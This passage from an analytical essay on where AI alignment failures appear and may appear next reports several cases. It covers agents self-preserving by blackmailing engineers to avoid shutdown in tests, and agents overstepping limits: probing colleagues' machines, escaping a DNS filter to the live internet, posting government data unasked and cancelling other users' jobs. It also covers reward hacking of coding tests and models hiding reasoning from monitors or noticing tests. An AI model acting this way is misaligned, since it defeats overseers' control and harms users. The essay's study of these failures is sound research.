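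These incidents also don't mean that agents misbehave whenever they can. In a separate evaluation, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory would try to sabotage safety research, and confirmed no attempts (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

### Inside OpenAI

AI companies are among the first users of their own most capable agents, so some failures happen before any customer sees the model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reports that when its staff used a model built to work on one problem for a long time, it failed in new ways that tests before internal release had missed. The company paused access. In one of the milder examples, the model found that a resource was missing and, without a good reason, started exploring other machines belonging to the employee it was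 working for. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

A larger pause followed in September. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet. On September 20 the agent found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1.

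Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months. Hours before announcing it, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. One collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that after the first pause, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff must pause the training run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

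The September escape is weaker evidence of misalignment than the AISI incident. The gap in the filter was an ordinary engineering error. Whether the agent also did something wrong depends on what it had been told about the live internet, since an agent looking for an answer might use any page that loads. The escape affected few people outside OpenAI, if any. It is only potentially a failure at scale, because what a model learns in training can pass to every copy the company later releases.

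### What incident databases can and can't count

A database of all known incidents may be a better guide than individual cases, which are easy to pick selectively, but totals vary widely between databases. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database largely from news reports. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news articles automatically, listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards by autumn 2026. That is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total, mostly because the two count different things.

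Neither total is a count of alignment failures. According to the security firm RockCyber, nine of the 37 incidents that the AI Incident Database added in June 2024 involved disinformation or deepfakes, in which the AI usually does what its user intends. Eight were about safety and reliability, seven about bias and other algorithmic failures, and five about privacy.

The AI Incident Database records sectors under one of its classification schemes, but too few incidents have been classified to rank domains with any confidence. Under the same scheme, researchers have identified 43 incidents of unequal treatment by race and 21 by sex, while the database has more than 1,600 incident numbers. A sector could move up such a ranking because researchers had classified more of its incidents, even if AI there had become safer.

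Better classification still wouldn't produce a failure rate. The number of reports from a domain is roughly

$$R = N \times f \times v$$

where *N* is the number of times people use AI there, *f* is the share of uses that fail and *v* is the share of failures that someone notices and reports. Suppose a driverless taxi service gives a million rides, one ride in 100,000 goes wrong, and journalists report nine failures out of ten. That makes nine reports. A chatbot with a billion conversations and the same failure rate has 10,000 failures. If one in a thousand gets reported, that makes ten. The counts look alike even though the chatbot has failed a thousand times as often in total. The chatbot would also produce ten reports if it failed a hundred times as often and people reported one failure in 100,000.

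Companies know *N* for their own products but seldom publish it by domain, and *v* varies enormously. A car that hits someone makes the news that day, but people don't report a feed that made them slightly angrier, and a patient with an unfairly low health score has no way to know. The press also writes more about AI when AI is in fashion. According to the OECD, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they get more coverage. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so the latest year may seem to have had fewer incidents than it did.

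OpenAI has tried to find failures that nobody reports by having AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then check whether ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI found that such conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of its own rules for its models. The method can't catch flattery that leaves people cheerful, and outsiders can't repeat it without the conversations.

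### Did failures follow deployment?

Alignment failures at scale have broadly followed the order in which domains adopted AI. They appeared first in recommendation feeds, then in assistants and coding agents, and there are no well-documented cases from building sites or home care. This pattern is partly true by definition, since AI can't fail at scale where hardly anyone uses it, so the domains that don't fit it are more informative.

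Card fraud screening and translation have run at large scale for years without an alignment failure as well documented as those in engagement ranking. Their known failures are mostly plain errors, such as a blocked payment or a mistranslated sentence. In fraud screening, the likely reason is that the proxy is close to the aim. Cardholders complain about charges they didn't make, so the bank soon learns which payments were fraudulent. There may also be alignment failures that nobody has looked hard enough to find. Customer service chatbots have made plain errors too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

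The health-risk score is an exception in the other direction. Hospitals have been slow to delegate treatment to AI, yet the score affected care for a very large number of patients years before chatbots. Hospitals adopted it early because it did an administrative task, where data were plentiful and no doctor had to sign off on a diagnosis. It fits the order of automation fairly well if we rank tasks rather than sectors.

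AI laboratories are the most important exception. The most elaborate deception on record came from models being tested in configurations that nobody sold. Engagement ranking has affected the most people and the July incident very few, but the system in the July incident departed further from what anyone wanted.

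## Where should alignment failures be expected next?

The domains that AI reached early have the most chances to produce alignment failures. If coding agents complete a thousand times as many tasks as AI tools in courts, the court tools would have to fail a thousand times as often per task to cause as many failures.

Where alignment failures appear depends on the failure rate as well as on how widely AI is deployed. Card fraud screening and translation have run at large scale for years with few known alignment failures. The failure rate depends partly on what developers reward in training.

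### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) argued that machine learning mostly helps people reach goals they can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use trial and error to learn whether electing Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants. Reducing reported crime is likewise easier than preventing crime, and AI will widen this gap by searching through far more strategies than people can.

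Christiano expected that people would at first notice when a measure had gone wrong and replace it. Eventually the whole system would become too complex for people to repair, so they would hand the repairs to AI as well, and that AI would pursue some other easily measured goal.

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and described a much nearer danger. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) connects the warning to Christiano's older argument, because training on ratings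 rewards a model for high scores and not for helping people.

These numbers are one expert's judgement, and they concern something far worse than gamed tests or flattery. They also don't show which domains will fail first. The 2019 argument is more useful for that, because it implies that failures will be most common where a score is easy to collect but doesn't match what people want.

The automatic graders that speed up AI's progress in a domain can also reward a model for gaming the score instead of doing the task. People who build training environments told Barber and Denain that this problem, called reward hacking, was one of their main concerns. A model asked to fix a bug may search for a published solution, or look through the project's later history and copy the real fix. Making a grader resist such tricks takes many rounds of revision, though models had become less prone to them over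 the previous year.

Alignment failures may appear next in office work, because demand for training environments there is growing quickly. One interviewee complained that many of the website copies used for this training are hastily written and full of bugs. An agent that learns to file expense reports in a buggy copy could learn to exploit the bugs, for example by entering whatever makes the form accept the claim.

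The risk of alignment failures should be highest where a check is easy to run but covers only part of what people want. Software tests rarely measure whether other programmers can maintain the code, and checking that every box on a form is filled in doesn't show that the entries are true. Easy checking isn't dangerous in itself. For example, a model can hardly earn credit for a false proof in Lean.

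### How much anyone checks

The damage also depends on how much of AI's output anyone checks. Gan gives a simple formula for the share:

$$\text{share checked} = \min\left\{1,\ m + (1-m)\frac{V}{kG}\right\}$$

Here *m* is the share of checking that software can do at any volume, *V* is how much checking people have time for, *k* is how much of that time each item needs, and *G* is the number of items. In Gan's example, *m* is 0.2 and people have time for half the checking that software can't do, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If AI then doubles the number of items and nobody hires more checkers, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 percent.

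The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In both, people start with enough time to do half of the human checking, and AI then doubles output from 1,000 items to 2,000.

| | Code with tests (*m* = 0.8) | Legal or policy advice (*m* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share checked before | 90% | 55% |
| Share checked after | 85% | 32.5% |
| Unchecked items before | 100 | 450 |
| Unchecked items after | 300 | 1,350 |

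People were already working at full capacity, so they check none of the additional items, and the number of unchecked items triples in both cases. Code still does much better overall.

Gan's formula describes capacity and doesn't predict how many unchecked items are wrong. It also assumes that every automatic check is sound. If an agent games the tests, its faulty code still counts as checked, so an *m* of 0.8 is too high for code from an agent that has learned to do this.

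Code usually gets further checks after release, when a program crashes or a user complains. But a contract clause that favours the wrong side may cause no trouble until a dispute five years later, and nobody may ever trace a bad policy to a memo that left out inconvenient evidence. Alignment failures could therefore be most common in coding but stay hidden longest in advice.

Human checking can also get worse without becoming rarer. Gan looked at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where reviews have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. The reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Gan also suggests that if people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, automating junior work will reduce the supply of good checkers when those juniors would have become senior. No one has tested this yet.

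Checking the models themselves is becoming harder too. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Christiano added in Toronto that models can notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

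### Faults that travel with the model

A failure learned in one domain may spread to others, because many domains use the same general models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write bad code. The researchers deliberately chose the bad examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

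Good behaviour doesn't always carry over to new situations so easily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to prevent a shutdown. It mainly attributes this to the models' alignment training, nearly all of which had used ordinary chats and so prepared them poorly for situations where they could act through software tools.

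The researchers then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent. The best training material, in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, was quite different from the tests. It matched the best of the other results with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

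A company that trains a model on situations similar to those in a safety test, then relies on that test alone, can overestimate how safe the model is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if developers first train them on different documents about how they should behave. Lindsey writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in coding will do so in insurance, or that a fault found in coding is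 limited to coding.

Sharing a model also makes domains more likely to fail together. Suppose law, medicine, banking, insurance and software each use a different model, and each model has a 2 percent chance of a serious hidden fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five domains fail in the same year is $0.02^5$, or about 3 in a billion. If all five use one model, and the fault affects every use, the chance is 2 percent. The average number of failing domains is 0.1 a year either way, but a society can cope with one failing domain more easily than with five at once. Real cases fall in between, since companies add their own instructions and checks.

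Copies of a model can also make the same choice when they would do better to make different ones. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. At one point nine jobs remained, and the servers had room for six and two. When agents using Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that the larger server could recover from a failure and saw proof that it had, all nine chose it. Six jobs got done, and the smaller server went unused. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread the requests out in two of the models tested. The agents weren't misaligned, since each was sensibly trying to finish its own job, but a shared fault could similarly affect many copies at once.

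Christiano's 2019 post describes an extreme case in which a war, disaster or cyberattack pushes many automated systems into unfamiliar conditions and they fail together. In that scenario, some of the systems also seek influence, and they stop cooperating once they have more to gain from the chaos than from cooperating. A shared fault could cause a smaller joint failure even if none of the systems sought influence.

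### Teams of agents

Large software projects are a natural use for teams of agents, but a team can behave worse than a single agent using the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

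No agent could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 patients at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how many sick patients to miss in order to save money.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

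Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

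Calling this an alignment failure assumes the single agent's choice was right. The teams' programs missed more patients but cost less, and low cost was a stated goal. Still, the instructions said that a missed case was fatal, and some agents saw the harm but did nothing about it because it was outside their part of the job. The study covers only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

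Agents that work for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. When researchers shared a limited computing budget, separate agents using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and the single agent achieved 64 percent. In larger groups, many agents did nothing. Agents using OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while those using Opus 5 never did.

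Much of this is poor coordination rather than misalignment. Cancelling a stranger's job is closer to an alignment failure, particularly because runs with such interference usually produced more value. The agents were increasing the total value at the expense of someone who hadn't agreed.

The remedies differed between settings. A lead agent helped with the computing budget. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of teams using Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. Domains that adopt teams later may therefore need some remedies other than those that worked in software.

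### Is it safer to fail early?

There is a good case for letting failures happen first in the domains AI automates early. A programmer can usually undo a bad change within minutes, and developers can fix the model before hospitals and courts depend on it. In a reply to Christiano's 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse harms such as feeds that maximize clicks. But he thought that if people had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

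Some evidence supports the optimistic half of this argument. Newer models are less prone to gaming tests than some earlier ones were, and the work on blackmail led Anthropic to training that also helped in other situations.

The main objection is that repeated repairs may leave only the failures that nobody notices. Another reply to Christiano imagines a system rewarded for lower crime rates that makes the forms for reporting crimes longer. People quickly notice and stop it, but after many such repairs the system might find a method they don't notice. The commenter was fairly unworried because this would take so many rounds, but AI systems can now go through many rounds of training quickly. Christiano also warned that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized failure to warn them before a large one.

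Software errors can also affect the world outside software, because hospitals and banks run on code. The agents in the July 2026 security tests reached real people through an internet connection. Early failures are most useful when developers test each fix in a setting very different from where they found the problem, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

Among the domains automated early, this reassurance is weakest for AI research, which AI companies have strong reasons to automate. Mistakes there can be hard to detect and undo. If an agent distorts an experiment and a company uses the result to train its next model, every copy of that model may inherit the problem and could pass it on by helping to train a successor.

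Another weakness of automated safety research is that its success is, in Anthropic's words, "enormously challenging" to measure. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train other models to improve their scores on public benchmarks of alignment failures. But a benchmark score is only a proxy for alignment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already done well on one alignment test while still misbehaving elsewhere. An automated researcher could be much faster than a person at finding ways to raise a score without improving alignment.

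In the interview with Patel, Christiano said that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while progress is very fast. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise they might be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

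AI companies can watch their own agents more closely than most customers can, and they can stop a training run when something looks wrong. In the AISI evaluation, four leading models made no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research. This is only moderately reassuring, because models can sometimes recognize a test. A failure in any one experiment may be unlikely, but it could do much more harm than a failure in ordinary programming.

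### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The predictions below follow from these arguments, and their probabilities are rough judgements. A case counts only if a developer, court, public body or named researcher publishes evidence of an alignment failure, rather than an ordinary error or deliberate misuse.

| Domain | Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | During 2027, a developer or outside tester reports that a newly released leading model games coding tests | 95% | Published tests of every new leading model look for this and find none |
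| Office administration | By the end of 2027, someone documents an agent entering false information in a real company's records to satisfy an automatic check | 70% | No documented case by then, although companies use such agents widely |
| Legal and policy advice | By the end of 2028, an audit finds that a widely used system consistently slanted its advice for at least a year before anyone noticed | 35% | Experts recheck at least 500 randomly chosen pieces of advice from each of three leading systems and find no consistent slant |
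| Teams of software agents | By the end of 2027, researchers find that teams using another company's models also make less safe choices than single agents on the sepsis task | 80% | Tests of models from three other companies find no clear gap |
| Several domains at once | By the end of 2028, a company withdraws or repairs a model because one alignment failure affected business customers in at least three sectors | 50% | No such withdrawal or repair by then |
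| AI research | By the end of 2028, an AI company discloses that it based a training decision on a result that an agent had gamed or falsified | 55% | Outside auditors with full access to two leading companies' records find no such case |
| Home care and construction | No alignment failure in a robot harms more than 100 people before the end of 2028 | 97% | One documented case |

Failures in legal advice and AI research can stay hidden, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence against those two predictions, and refuting them would require audits. The wider argument would be in serious doubt if office agents reached millions of users by the end of 2028 and careful audits found that they hardly ever gamed their checks. It would also be in doubt if most documented failures came from domains where few people use AI.
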